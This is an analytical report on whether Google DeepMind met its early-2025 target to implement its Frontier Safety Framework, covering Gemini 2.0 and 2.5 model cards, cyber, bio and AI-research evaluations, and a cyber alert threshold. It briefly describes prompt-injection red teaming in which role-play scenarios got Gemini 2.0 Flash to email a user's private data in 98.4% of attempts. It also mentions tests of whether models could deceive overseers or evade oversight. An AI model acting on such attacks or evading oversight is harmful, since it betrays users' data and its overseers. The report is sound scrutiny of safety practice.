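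*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which tracked revisions by Google DeepMind and xAI, describes how outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is adapting or weakening its commitments without a log of changes and the reasons for them. A company may also simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice, or the reverse. The study contrasts this with Anthropic, which gave an explanation when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally.

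The two interpretations are compatible, and the most likely explanation combines them. The pilot probably produced the mapping and the safety-case process, which staff had been working on since 2024. Removing the date and the numbers made version 1.0 much harder to measure, though no public evidence shows that anyone intended this.

### Later accounts

Press coverage of the revision adds little. Semafor also interviewed Helen King, the company's senior director of responsibility and a co-author of the post that set the target, but quoted neither her nor Lue on whether the company had met it. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's new AI safety guidelines* overstates the company's claim. It reports Google DeepMind as saying that "these safety measures", meaning the ones in version 2.0, were already part of Gemini 2.0's development. The company had claimed only that it had built the framework (the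 first version) into its processes for evaluating models like Gemini 2.0.

The most concrete later evidence for the first reading is Google's April 2025 report to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. Google (2025) wrote that Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews data from tests of a model's performance, and that the council's decisions "inform releases". Google did not say whether the council could block a release, or what it would do if a model reached an alert threshold.

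In September 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that version 3.0 incorporated "lessons learned from implementing previous versions". Only two versions had come before, so the plural "versions" means they were counting version 1.0 as implemented. They named none of the lessons and did not mention the target. Version 3.0 provides for an update at least once a year, including an assessment of "our adherence to the Framework". Google's governance bodies are to review this assessment, but Google did not commit to publishing it.

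Rohin Shah, who helped write all the early versions, has since discussed implementation in more general terms. In an interview recorded in December 2025, he argued that implementing safety work within an AI company's competing constraints is a bigger problem than working out what work to do, according to a summary by the podcast host Robert Wiblin. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote that version 2.0 had "substantially strengthened" the framework, and credited the framework with getting Google to start on mitigations well before it needed them. They were assessing their own work and gave no dates that would show how much of the framework was in place by early 2025.

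Google DeepMind's web page on the framework lists all four versions with their publication dates, but gives no date on which the company finished implementing any of them.

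## What do the Gemini 2.0 releases show?

Google released its Gemini 2.0 models between December 2024 and February 2025, as the early 2025 target came due. Google DeepMind named them as its example of models it had evaluated under the framework. If the framework was in use by then, there should be evidence of it in these releases.

Before the end of March 2025, Google published very little about how the Gemini 2.0 models had done on dangerous-capability tests. The main exception was *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google staff, first posted that month, which reported how well one Gemini 2.0 model could hack. Most of the other evidence appeared later, in documents about the next generation of models, Gemini 2.5.

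In the timeline below, an "experimental" release is one that Google offers for trial and feedback, before general availability.

| Date | What Google released | What it published about the framework at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | 2.0 Flash, experimental | Nothing in the launch post |
| 4 February 2025 | Version 2.0 of the framework | The statement that it had implemented the framework, with Gemini 2.0 as the example |
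| 5 February | 2.0 Flash, generally available; 2.0 Pro, experimental; 2.0 Flash-Lite, public preview | Nothing in the launch post |
| March | Research paper on cyberattacks | Scores for the experimental 2.0 Flash, with no alert threshold to compare them with |
| 10 and 15 April | Model cards for 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.0 Flash | In the Flash card, one line listing framework evaluations among the tests done, without results |
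| 9 May | Updated model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Charts that include 2.0 models, and a statement that Google had relied on its 2.0 evaluations |
| June | Technical report on Gemini 2.5 and 2.0 | More charts, and an account of outside testing |

### The launch posts

Google's chief executive, the head of Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer included a section on safety in their December post, *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, 2024). They wrote that the company was working with outside experts and carrying out "extensive risk assessments and safety and assurance evaluations", and that the Responsibility and Safety Committee, an internal review group, had helped to identify risks. They also described red teaming in which Gemini 2.0 generates tests, and then training data to fix the problems they find. They did not mention the framework, or any test of whether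 the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network.

The safety section of the February post is shorter. Google described a training method in which Gemini criticizes its own answers, and automated red teaming against threats such as indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model is likely to read. This time Google left out the committee as well as the framework, although the day before, Google DeepMind had announced that it had implemented the framework.

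These omissions are weak evidence that anything was missing inside the company. A launch post is mostly an advertisement to developers, and Google had never promised to report framework results in one. The December phrase "assurance evaluations" may have included the framework tests. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), Google's technical report from June 2025, puts ordinary release tests and framework tests in the same section and introduces them all as "assurance evaluations". Google's April model card for 2.0 Flash, however, listed the two separately. Still, a member of the public would not have learned from Google's own announcements of Gemini 2.0 that the framework existed.

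### The model cards

A model card is a short document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The cards for Gemini 2.0 came out weeks after the models. Google Cloud's documentation page *Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite* gives 25 February 2025 as the release date of the stable version. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the Flash-Lite card to 10 April, 44 days later. The card for 2.0 Flash followed on 15 April, 69 days after that model became generally available and 125 days after its experimental release.

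Google's six-page *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) gives the model's scores on 13 performance benchmarks and the results of five automated tests, which measured such things as how often the model broke content rules and the tone of its refusals. It mentions the framework in one bullet point, in a list of the kinds of evaluation Google had carried out. Google did not say which CCLs the framework evaluations covered, how the model scored, or whether it reached an alert threshold. Google could have answered the last question in one sentence without helping an attacker.

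Google named refusing too often and sounding "preachy" as the model's main safety limitations. Naming only these would have been odd if the model had also set off a warning about cyberattacks, so the card suggests that the model reached no threshold, but readers have to infer this.

The card is more informative about who could stop a release, which was the last item on the checklist for full implementation. Google wrote that its Responsibility and Safety Council (evidently the December "Committee" under another name) had looked at data from assurance evaluations and "made release decisions", which presumably means it could refuse a release. In its report to the OECD the same month, Google wrote only that the council's decisions "inform releases". In June, the Gemini Team also used the weaker wording, describing a council that "informs release decisions". The difference matters, though perhaps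 nobody at Google thought so, because it determines whether the council could stop a launch or only advise against one. None of these documents gives an example of a model that the council held back.

Google DeepMind never published a model card for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google introduced the model in February 2025 as its best yet for coding and complex prompts, so it was probably the member of the family that most needed testing. Google DeepMind's list of model cards, which runs to November 2026, has no entry for 2.0 Pro, only a footnote explaining that the company released it "as an experimental model only". The list also omits 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, a version trained to reason at length before answering, which Google added to its Gemini app in February 2025.

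### The reports that Google promised

In the 2.0 Flash model card, Google promised a detailed technical report for each model family and additional reports on dangerous-capability evaluations "at regular cadences".

The technical report did appear, but it covers Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 together as a single "2.X" family. It describes four models, including 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. It uses data from 16 June 2025, so it came out more than four months after 2.0 Flash became generally available. Gemini 2.0 Pro is not one of the four and appears only in comparisons and in the account of outside testing.

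The delay kept useful safety information from customers, and the clearest example is a test unrelated to the framework. Google's launch post in February advertised its red teaming against indirect prompt injection but gave no results, so readers could tell that Google had tested the model but not how well it had done. In June, the Gemini Team reported attacking 2.0 Flash in 500 simulated conversations, trying to make it email a user's private data to an attacker. Two of their three methods worked less often than they had against the older 1.5 Flash. The third, which uses inventive scenarios such as role-play, succeeded in 98.4% of cases, 16.2 points more than against 1.5 Flash. By then, customers had been building products on 2.0 Flash for months.

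On 16 April, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) repeated the promise of separate reports on dangerous capabilities and added that one was "coming soon". By 9 May, Google had removed the promise from the card and added a long section of framework results. It seems to have decided to publish the results in the card itself, which is arguably a better place, since people who look up a model will find them there. But Google did not add results to the 2.0 Flash card, which still carries its original date of 15 April, and no separate report on Gemini 2.0's dangerous capabilities seems to have followed. Apart from the cyber paper, the 2.0 scores were published only as points of comparison for a newer model.

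### Does the "experimental" label explain the delay?

Gemini 2.5 Pro led journalists to notice the missing documents. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published in Fortune on 9 April 2025, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote that Google had released the model in late March without a model card. They called this an apparent violation of promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023, to the G7 countries later that year, and in Seoul.

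A Google DeepMind spokesperson had told them a week earlier that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson mentioned development evaluations and assurance evaluations but did not name the framework, and did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Google published the three cards within a week after the article. Bad publicity may have sped up their release, although Google had evidently planned at least the 2.5 Pro card before the article.

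In a later article, Fortune quoted a Google spokesperson who called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and said a fuller technical report would come once the final version was fully available. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation in the new 2.5 Pro model card "meager".

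Google's position, then, was that it publishes full documentation when a model becomes generally available. In the footnote about 2.0 Pro, Google applies the same reasoning to a model that never reached general availability. The position has some merit, because a company may replace an experimental model within weeks, and a detailed report on a version that no longer exists isn't much use. Early users also find problems that the developer would want to fix before formally describing the model.

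The "experimental" label is a poor guide to how many people can use a model. Google offered the experimental 2.0 Flash to Gemini users worldwide on its first day, and it gave 2.0 Pro to Gemini Advanced users. A model's trial status would not matter to someone seeking help with a cyberattack. The framework also made no exception for trials until version 2.0.

The reasoning for 2.0 Pro, even if accepted, does not explain the delay in publishing the model card for 2.0 Flash. Google declared 2.0 Flash ready for production use on 5 February and published its card almost ten weeks later. Flash-Lite's card came more than six weeks after its stable release. By Google's own rule, both cards were overdue before Fortune asked about 2.5 Pro.

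Google had a better excuse for 2.0 Flash than the one it gave. Nolan and Kahn describe the White House pledge as covering major releases "more powerful than the current state of the art". 2.0 Flash was a fast, cheap "workhorse", so one could argue that the pledge did not cover it, even though it beat Google's own 1.5 Pro on key benchmarks. That argument depends on the model's modest abilities and would be much harder to make for 2.0 Pro.

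A late card is also a failure to publish on time, which is separate from a failure to test. Version 1.0 contained no promise to publish results, so Google could have implemented every procedure in it and still told the public nothing until April.

### The scores that came out later

The most detailed numbers for any Gemini 2.0 model are in the paper by Rodriguez and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind. They drew on more than 12,000 real cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, worked out which stages of an attack are hardest for the attacker, and chose 50 challenges that test the skills needed at those stages. An outside firm, Pattern Labs, had built the challenges and kept them private, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. In each challenge, the model had up to 30 commands to break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of text.

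The experimental version of 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50:

| Difficulty | Solved | Who could be expected to solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 2 of 2 | Anyone who can follow basic instructions |
| Easy | 4 of 8 | A practitioner with limited experience |
| Medium | 4 of 28 | Someone able to combine several steps, such as two different exploits |
| Hard | 1 of 12 | An experienced practitioner, with difficulty |

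The model succeeded most often at operational security (staying hidden during and after an attack), at 40%, and least often at exploiting vulnerabilities, at about 6%. It often got command syntax slightly wrong or kept trying small variations on an idea that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model lacked the skills to give attackers "breakthrough capabilities".

The paper does not mention an alert threshold, so it cannot show on its own that Gemini 2.0 Flash was below one. Google later used the same set of challenges to judge whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was near a cyber critical capability level. Excluding the two strawman tasks, 2.0 Flash solved 9 of the 48 challenges, and the March version of 2.5 Pro, which set off a warning, solved 21.

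That gap probably exaggerates the difference between the generations. In the technical report, the Gemini Team counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once, and they gave 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge but the other models only 10 to 30. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts at a challenge has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, 45% in 30 and 64% in 50. The Gemini Team also left five challenges out of 2.0 Pro's evaluation and warned that its results were not directly comparable. An early warning evaluation should give a model every reasonable chance to show what it can do, so it matters if the 2.0 models had fewer attempts.

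Google also ran 2.0 models on its older hacking tests. The Gemini Team reported that the two easier sets were now "largely saturated" and that scores had changed little between 2.0 and 2.5. Since 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 challenges in one set and 11 of 13 in the other, the 2.0 models must have solved nearly as many. No Gemini model had done well on the hardest set, where 2.5 Pro solved only 1 of 13.

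For biology and chemistry, Google gave successive Gemini models multiple-choice questions from three outside collections, repeating each test 100 times with the answers shuffled. Scores generally rose from one model to the next. Specialists also asked the models open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They found 2.5 Pro more accurate and detailed than 2.0, but noted that 2.0 could already produce many of the same ideas, sometimes from a single prompt. They judged that no Gemini model could reliably get someone through all the key bottlenecks in developing a weapon.

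Outside groups tested 2.0 Pro as well. The Gemini Team wrote that this external testing programme concentrates on the most capable models and had not covered any Flash model by June 2025. That is a sensible use of limited time, because a weaker model is unlikely to be dangerous if a stronger one is safe. But 2.0 Pro has no model card, so the only 2.0 models with cards are ones the programme had not tested.

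### When did Google run the tests?

The later documents leave little doubt that Google tested Gemini 2.0 for dangerous capabilities, but they give much less evidence of when. Charts drawn in May don't establish the timing, because Google could have tested Gemini 2.0 after its release just to compare a newer model with it.

The May card for 2.5 Pro makes that explanation unlikely. Google wrote that its results for the 2.0 models had made it confident that the next generation would probably stay below every CCL. This makes sense only if Google had the 2.0 results before the 2.5 results. It probably had them before it released 2.5 Pro on 25 March. The remark also implies that no 2.0 model had reached an alert threshold, since the safety buffer gives that assurance only after a result below the threshold.

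The other remark concerns tests of whether a model could deceive its overseers. Google declined to compare the two generations because it had improved those tests significantly "since we evaluated Gemini 2.0". If it had tested 2.0 only for comparison, it would have used the new tests for both models, so it must have tested 2.0 earlier. (Version 1.0 of the framework had no CCL for deception, so Google went further here than the original framework required.) Together with the March paper on cyberattacks, the remark makes it close to certain that Google had tested 2.0 models by the end of March 2025.

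It is harder to tell whether Google tested the models before release, and the evidence is mostly Google's own word. In the 2.0 Flash card, the company wrote that it ran its evaluations "prior to release" and listed the framework tests among them. Nothing published contradicts this. But 2.0 Flash had two releases, eight weeks apart, and Google updated the model in between, so the phrase could refer to either release. The sentence is also about "Gemini 2.0 models" in general, so Google could have run the framework tests on 2.0 Pro and relied on them for Flash. The card links to version 2.0 of the framework, which Google published only the day before general availability. If Google ran the tests before the December launch, it must have used version 1.0 or an unpublished draft of version 2.0.

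The outside testing is equally hard to date. The Gemini Team wrote that the groups had worked on "early versions" of 2.0 Pro. This suggests testing before release but doesn't establish it, because Google had been sharing early versions of Gemini 2.0 with developers since late 2024, and a group could have tested one that was already public.

Without the missing dates, it is unclear whether Google kept to the quarterly schedule in version 1.0. Assuming it tested 2.5 Pro around its release on 25 March, the gap was 104 days if the previous round took place just before the launch of 2.0 Flash on 11 December, about two weeks too long. If the previous round took place just before the releases of 5 February, the gap was about seven weeks, which is within the three-month limit. Google may also have run other rounds that it never published. Either gap would count as testing "regularly" under version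 2.0.

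## Was there a test for every danger threshold by early 2025?

Google probably did not have a test for every threshold by early 2025. Published evidence shows that it had a relevant test in use by the end of March 2025 for four of the seven CCLs in version 1.0. A suitable test existed for a fifth, the full automation of AI research, but it is unclear whether Google was using it yet. Google had no dedicated test for models that speed up AI research without automating it, and it published none for models that help experts create new biological threats.

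The May 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most useful source. In it, Google described how it had tested for each CCL in version 2.0 and acknowledged several gaps.

### The test suites

Google's older hacking suite tests whether a model can break into computers without human help. Phuong and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, published it in March 2024, two months before the framework. The suite has 76 easy challenges from a public collection, 13 of medium difficulty that Google wrote itself, and 13 hard ones from Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. (The public collection had 81, but five needed internet access, which Google doesn't allow in these tests.)

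Google considers this suite relevant only to the cyber autonomy CCL. A model that fails the challenges can't carry out whole attacks alone, but it might still help a human attacker with stages that the suite leaves out. Google therefore needed another test for the cyber enablement CCL, which covers helping human attackers.

Rodriguez and colleagues supplied it in March 2025 with a set of 50 challenges. They used records of past attacks and experts' estimates of each stage's relative cost to find the hardest stages of seven common types of attack, such as phishing and denial of service. They then picked challenges that involved finding and exploiting a weakness, avoiding detection, or working through a simulated network. They ran the model with both Google's agent software and the vendor's to check that the results were consistent.

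The design rests on the idea that AI does the most damage where it makes an expensive stage of an attack cheap. This fits version 2.0 of the framework, in which Google defined the successor to the enablement CCL as cutting the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. But Rodriguez and colleagues reported success rates and a chart of where costs might fall, and gave no overall estimate to compare with that threshold. The model also works alone in every challenge, so the results measure its value to a human attacker only indirectly. Google called the set of challenges a "proxy for uplift capability" and reasoned that automating even part of these skills could save attackers resources.

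For biology, Google has six sets of multiple-choice questions on virology, laboratory work, and general knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons. Google considers this knowledge necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a model that can't answer the questions is less likely to be dangerous, but a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. As models improve, fewer can be ruled out this way, and Google has to rely more on open-ended questions from its specialists. These range from questions a beginner might ask to ones that would take a doctorate and years of experience to pose. The specialists judge how accurate, complete and usable the answers are.

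Expert assessment of this kind predates the framework. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, describes human assessment of answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The report also covers self-proliferation, the risk closest to the autonomy CCL. Google gave AI agents difficult tasks related to acquiring resources and improving themselves, and found that the agents were not close to succeeding at most of the tasks.

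Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, criticized Google for explaining its biology results without comparing the models' scores with those of human experts or saying what result would change its mind. Other companies were mostly no better. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) counts Google's report on 2.5 Pro among the most detailed of spring 2025.

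The test for AI research is RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024. It has seven machine learning tasks, each of which takes a skilled person several hours. In one, the model has to speed up a training script without changing the model that the script produces. Google ran five of the seven, again leaving out those that need internet access.

Google also ran 16 challenges to test whether a model could get around human oversight, but they address CCLs that were not in version 1.0, and their results can't be compared with those for Gemini 2.0.

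### The seven CCLs, one by one

| CCL in version 1.0 | Test that addressed it | First published | In use by early 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level 1 | Self-proliferation tasks | In the Gemini 1.0 report, before the framework | Yes, on earlier models; no published result for Gemini 2.0 |
| Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Multiple-choice and expert-judged questions | Expert-judged: in the Gemini 1.0 report. Multiple-choice collections: from 2024 | Yes |
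| Bio expert enablement level 1 | No dedicated test published | Never | No evidence of one |
| Cyber autonomy level 1 | The older hacking suite | March 2024 | Yes |
| Cyber enablement level 1 | The set of 50 challenges, as a proxy | March 2025 | Yes, though published only in the last month |
| Machine learning R&D level 1 (speeding up research) | No dedicated test; Google argued from RE-Bench results | The argument: spring 2025 | No |
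| Machine learning R&D level 2 (automating research) | RE-Bench | November 2024, by METR | Unclear; the first published Gemini result is for 2.5 Pro |

Google may have had some evidence on the bio expert CCL, because its specialists' questions went up to expert level. But that CCL covers helping an expert develop a threat that doesn't yet exist, which is a different ability from answering questions that experts can already answer. Google could also have had a test that it thought too sensitive to describe, and it had no reason to mention one after it removed the CCL in February 2025.

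A test also needs an alert threshold to work as an early warning evaluation. Google wrote that it compares results with "internal alert thresholds", and it must have had at least one by spring 2025, because Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one. Google did not publish the values in the card. Stein-Perlman thought the reported hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, but objected that Google had not said what scores would suggest danger.

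In the card, Google also stated that it did not run open-ended assessments of chemical risks itself. That is a gap under version 2.0, which has a CCL covering chemical weapons, but not under version 1.0, whose only weapons CCLs were biological. Still, the statement is in some tension with version 1.0's claim that Google's existing evaluations already covered chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. That claim may have been true in a loose sense. By spring 2025, one of the multiple-choice sets was about chemistry, and outside groups that tested the models for Google also covered chemistry.

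### How Google ruled out a danger it had not tested for

The most important gap was in testing whether models could speed up AI research. Google wrote in the card, "We do not yet have dedicated evaluations for this CCL". It still concluded, using what it called an inability argument, that 2.5 Pro had "likely" not reached the CCL.

An inability argument concludes that a model is safe because it couldn't do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) explain how to build one for cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could cause harm, starting with those that demand the least skill, chooses tasks that stand in for the abilities needed, and shows that the model fails them. At each step, the developer has to defend an assumption, such as that the tasks are a good guide to real attacks. Goemans and colleagues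 also want developers to write down "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. Google pointed readers to this template in a footnote to version 2.0 of its framework.

Google's own argument takes up one sentence of the card. With its assumptions filled in, it goes like this:

1. To speed up AI progress substantially, for example by doubling its pace, a model would have to automate or greatly speed up a significant fraction of research work.
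2. A model that could do that would do well on RE-Bench.
3. Google's tests drew out what the model was able to do.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on RE-Bench compared with human experts.
5. So the model probably can't speed up AI progress substantially.

Simple arithmetic supports the claim about a significant fraction. Suppose researchers' time is the only bottleneck, and a model makes a fraction f of their work s times as fast. Research overall then becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. To double the pace, the model would have to do half of the work, even if it finished that half instantly. If it only tripled the speed of the work it helped with, it would have to help with three quarters of all the work.

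The link between research and RE-Bench is weaker. By the same formula, a model would also double the pace of research by making every part of the work twice as fast. It might do this by fixing bugs and answering questions while a person stayed in charge, even if it couldn't complete a project alone. RE-Bench measures only what the model does alone. Google recognized this problem in cybersecurity and declined to use its older hacking suite to rule out help for human attackers, but it did not apply the same reasoning to research. In Google's defence, a model that makes little progress on a task lasting a few hours is unlikely to transform the work of people whose projects last months. This argument is convincing when the model's score is very low.

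It is not clear that the score was very low. In the text of the card, Google wrote that 2.5 Pro achieved roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average, and based the inability argument on its "poor median performance". But the summary table in the same card gives an average score of 0.73, where 0 is the weak solution the model starts from and 1 is a good solution written by a person. Stein-Perlman explains that Google originally gave the model one attempt, which produced a score of about 0.15, and later recalculated the score to allow several. Google noted in the card that it had corrected the table and a chart using METR's method, but it evidently did not change the argument.

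Stein-Perlman prefers the higher figure, because people using a model can often try several times and keep the best result. He is surely right for an inability argument, which has to show that a model can't do the work, because a low median shows only that it usually doesn't. A researcher who wants a faster script can run the model dozens of times and keep the fastest version. The model's score of 0.73 was still below that of human experts, but "poor" was no longer a fair description.

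By June, Google no longer mentioned the median. It argued instead that 2.5 Pro was below the alert threshold for fully automating research, so the model probably couldn't speed research up much either. Google had set that threshold above human performance because RE-Bench tasks are short and need little background knowledge, which makes them unusually easy for AI. A threshold that high is reasonable for full automation, since a model could beat experts at eight-hour tasks and still be unable to run a research programme. But it is a bad way to rule out acceleration, because a model could match experts on these tasks and save them a great deal of time without reaching the threshold.

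Outsiders can't easily assess the assumption that the tests drew out the model's full ability. Google checked a sample of runs for software faults and cheating and found nothing that it thought would invalidate the results. Such checks can't show whether the model would have scored higher with better tools or instructions. Stein-Perlman thinks companies generally underestimate their models for this reason.

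An inability argument holds as long as the test is easier than the real task and the model fails it despite serious efforts to help it succeed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which Google also cited in version 2.0, predicts that early safety cases will rely on such arguments. Once models cross the danger thresholds, developers will have to argue instead that nobody can use the models' abilities to cause unacceptable harm.

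In early 2025, the argument would have been stronger for Gemini 2.0 than for 2.5 Pro, because the 2.0 models were weaker. But the argument depends on a RE-Bench score, and Google did not report one for any 2.0 model. Google compared 2.5 Pro with human experts and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Relying on the previous model's results

Judging by its May model card, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 based on its tests of Gemini 2.0, and relied on the safety buffer to cover the progress between the two models. That works only if a model's abilities don't improve by more than the buffer between rounds of testing.

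Google calls this the approximate continuity assumption, and its researchers defend it in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They assume that general AI abilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and research effort. They do not assume smooth progress over time, since AI might speed up research so much that years of progress happen in months. They also allow for some sudden improvements if they are rare, not too large, and limited to a narrow ability.

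The evidence for the assumption is fairly good. Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, and scores on broad sets of AI tests tend to rise steadily. Scores on single tasks are less predictable, but models have seldom gone from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. The paper gives two examples of such leaps, one by GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and one by GPT-4 on a task chosen to make models fail. Both involved an increase in training compute of roughly tenfold or more, which is somewhat reassuring for a sixfold buffer, the minimum in version 1.0.

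Forecasts can still be very inaccurate. One study cited in the paper predicted overall scores across a tenfold increase in computing power with errors of up to 20 percentage points, which would be nearly ten challenges in a set of 48 hacking challenges. A buffer therefore has to allow for forecast error as well as expected progress.

The assumption also concerns general ability, whereas a CCL concerns a specific ability, such as helping with a cyberattack. The paper responds that severe harm usually takes a complex plan, so a model that suddenly improves at one part will probably still fail at others. This is plausible for a model acting alone, but less reassuring when a skilled person can do the other parts, which is the situation the CCLs on helping attackers are meant to cover.

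The paper acknowledges another weakness, which is that most studies of sudden gains keep the software around a model fixed and vary its scale. Better software, or extra training after the main run, can raise a model's abilities cheaply and might produce bigger jumps. Google had seen a similar gain, noting in the card that Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance on the older hacking suite had "increased significantly" since it first reported the results, probably because of better post-training and agent software. Gemini 2.5 Pro was trained to reason before answering, so some of its gains over 2.0 may have come from the kind of improvement that the evidence covers least.

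Version 1.0 suited the continuity assumption better than version 2.0 does. If progress is smooth relative to computing power and other inputs, a developer should test at fixed steps in those inputs, as the sixfold rule required. According to the paper, very large jumps are especially rare when the measurements are close together in scale. By the time the paper came out in April 2025, Google had replaced the sixfold rule with a rule to test "regularly". The new rule still covered exceptional jumps, and Google later explained that it had run the full suite on 2.5 Pro because the model had improved markedly across the board.

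The assumption seems to have held for 2.5 Pro, since the model reached one alert threshold, for cyberattacks, but in Google's judgment no CCL. Google used the same reasoning for the next version, released 42 days later, on 6 May. It repeated some of the cyber tests, because the March version had reached that alert threshold, and relied on the March results for everything else, which was a sensible use of the buffer.

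Relying on tests of a stronger model is safer still, because it requires no assumption about how smoothly AI improves, only confidence that the new model is weaker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, relied on results for Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached no CCL, because 3 Flash was less capable.

### Did Google keep to its testing schedule?

Nobody outside Google can check, because Google has not published the dates of its tests. The experimental releases of 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro were 104 days apart, but the gap between their tests may have been different. Rodriguez and colleagues do not say when they ran their challenges on 2.0 Flash.

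The date of the 2.5 Pro tests is just as uncertain. The "assurance evaluations" that Google told Fortune it had done before the release may not have included the framework tests, which the card lists separately. Google could have run the framework tests at any time up to 9 May, when it updated the card. If Google ran only one round of tests on each generation of models, between that generation's first release and the latest date the documents allow, the two rounds could have been up to 149 days apart.

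Even exact dates might not settle the matter. In version 1.0, Google aimed to test after every three months "of fine-tuning progress", which is not quite the same as every three calendar months. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also more than a fine-tuned version of 2.0 Flash. It had learned from later data, as Google gives its knowledge cutoff as January 2025, compared with June 2024 for 2.0 Flash. So the sixfold rule might have applied too.

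If effective compute grew fiftyfold a year, as Epoch AI's best estimates imply, it would about triple in 104 days. Even at 250-fold yearly growth, it would increase less than fivefold. At these rates, the sixfold rule would not have required a test between the two releases. But the rates are averages for the whole field, and the step from a small, fast model to Google's most capable one could easily be larger. Google has not published the figures needed to calculate it.

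There is even less evidence about 2024. The 208 days between the publication of version 1.0 and the launch of 2.0 Flash were enough for two quarterly rounds, but Google published no results dated to that period. It did rerun the hacking suite on Gemini 1.5 Pro at some point, since the May card distinguishes the scores Google first reported from the improved ones. That might have been one of the quarterly rounds, or Google might have done it in 2025 for comparison with 2.5 Pro. Missing a round in 2024 would not have broken the target, because Google aimed to have the schedule working only by early 2025.

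## Were the protections ready when a model first set off a warning?

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released as an experimental model on 25 March 2025, was the first Gemini model to reach an alert threshold, in this case for help with serious cyberattacks. When Google disclosed this that spring, it was still working on its response plan. On 1 August, it reported that it had deployed protections against this danger. Google's security against theft of the model was probably good enough for a model at this level, but Google seems not to have named a security level until August.

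Version 2.0 of the framework had been in force for seven weeks when the model came out, and "early 2025" was nearly over. The alert therefore doesn't show whether Google had implemented version 1.0, but it is the earliest public evidence of how the company responded to a test result that called for action.

### What set off the alert

The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 8 easy challenges in Google's newer hacking test, 11 of the 28 medium ones and 4 of the 12 hard ones. Google considers the hard challenges typical of real attacks. Because the model failed most of them, Google concluded that it had not reached the CCL for helping human attackers.

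The alert meant that later models might reach the Critical Capability Level (CCL). Once a model crosses the alert threshold, Google can no longer count on the safety buffer to keep the next versions below the CCL. In the model card, Google warned that an updated model might reach it within months.

Outsiders can't tell how narrowly the model crossed the threshold, because Google has not published the threshold's value. The 2.0 models had evidently stayed below it, and 2.0 Flash had solved only one hard challenge. If Google simply counted solved challenges, the threshold lies between the two generations' scores. But Google may have given the hard challenges more weight, or relied partly on experts who read the model's attempts.

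The spring tests may also have understated what the model could do. In November 2025, Google credited its Gemini 2.5 models with solving 6 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 4. By then, it had given 2.5 Pro 100 attempts at each challenge, compared with 50 at most in the spring, and had made a few of the challenges harder. Another model in the 2.5 family may account for part of the gain. Any underestimate did no harm here because the alert went off anyway, but it could have mattered for a model that scored just below the threshold.

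### How the news came out

Google disclosed the alert in stages, after the model was already in public use.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | 8 | A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had completed development and assurance evaluations before the release |
| 16 April | 22 | The first model card listed framework evaluations among the tests, without results |
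| Between 16 April and 9 May | 22 to 45 | A revised card gave the results, including the cyber alert |
| 9 May | 45 | A further revision covered the new version of 6 May |
| 1 August | 129 | The card for a later model reported that Google had deployed mitigations |

The results may have first appeared in late April, but the exact day is uncertain. They must predate the 9 May card, because Google said in it that it had corrected a chart and recalculated some earlier scores. Google DeepMind's list of model cards doesn't settle the date, because it shows only the latest update to each card, which for 2.5 Pro is 27 June.

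For at least three weeks, and perhaps more than six, anyone could use the model but could not learn that it had set off a warning. Google had not promised to announce alerts, and users would have had little reason to act on this one because the model was below the CCL. The delay mattered more to people trying to judge whether the framework was working, who had no evidence until the results appeared.

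### Had Google finished the tests before the release?

The first model card, read literally, is the best evidence that Google tested 2.5 Pro under the framework before the public could use it. Google wrote there that it had conducted "a range of evaluations and red teaming activities" before release, and it included the framework evaluations in the list that followed.

By 9 May, Google had removed the words "prior to release" from the passage and moved the framework tests out of the list into a separate sentence in the present tense ("we perform testing"). Google may have been quietly correcting the claim, but it also reworded several other items in the list, so someone tidying the text may have cut the phrase without thinking about what it implied. It is also unclear which release Google meant in April, because the same model was first called "experimental" and later a "preview", and the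 April card used the second name.

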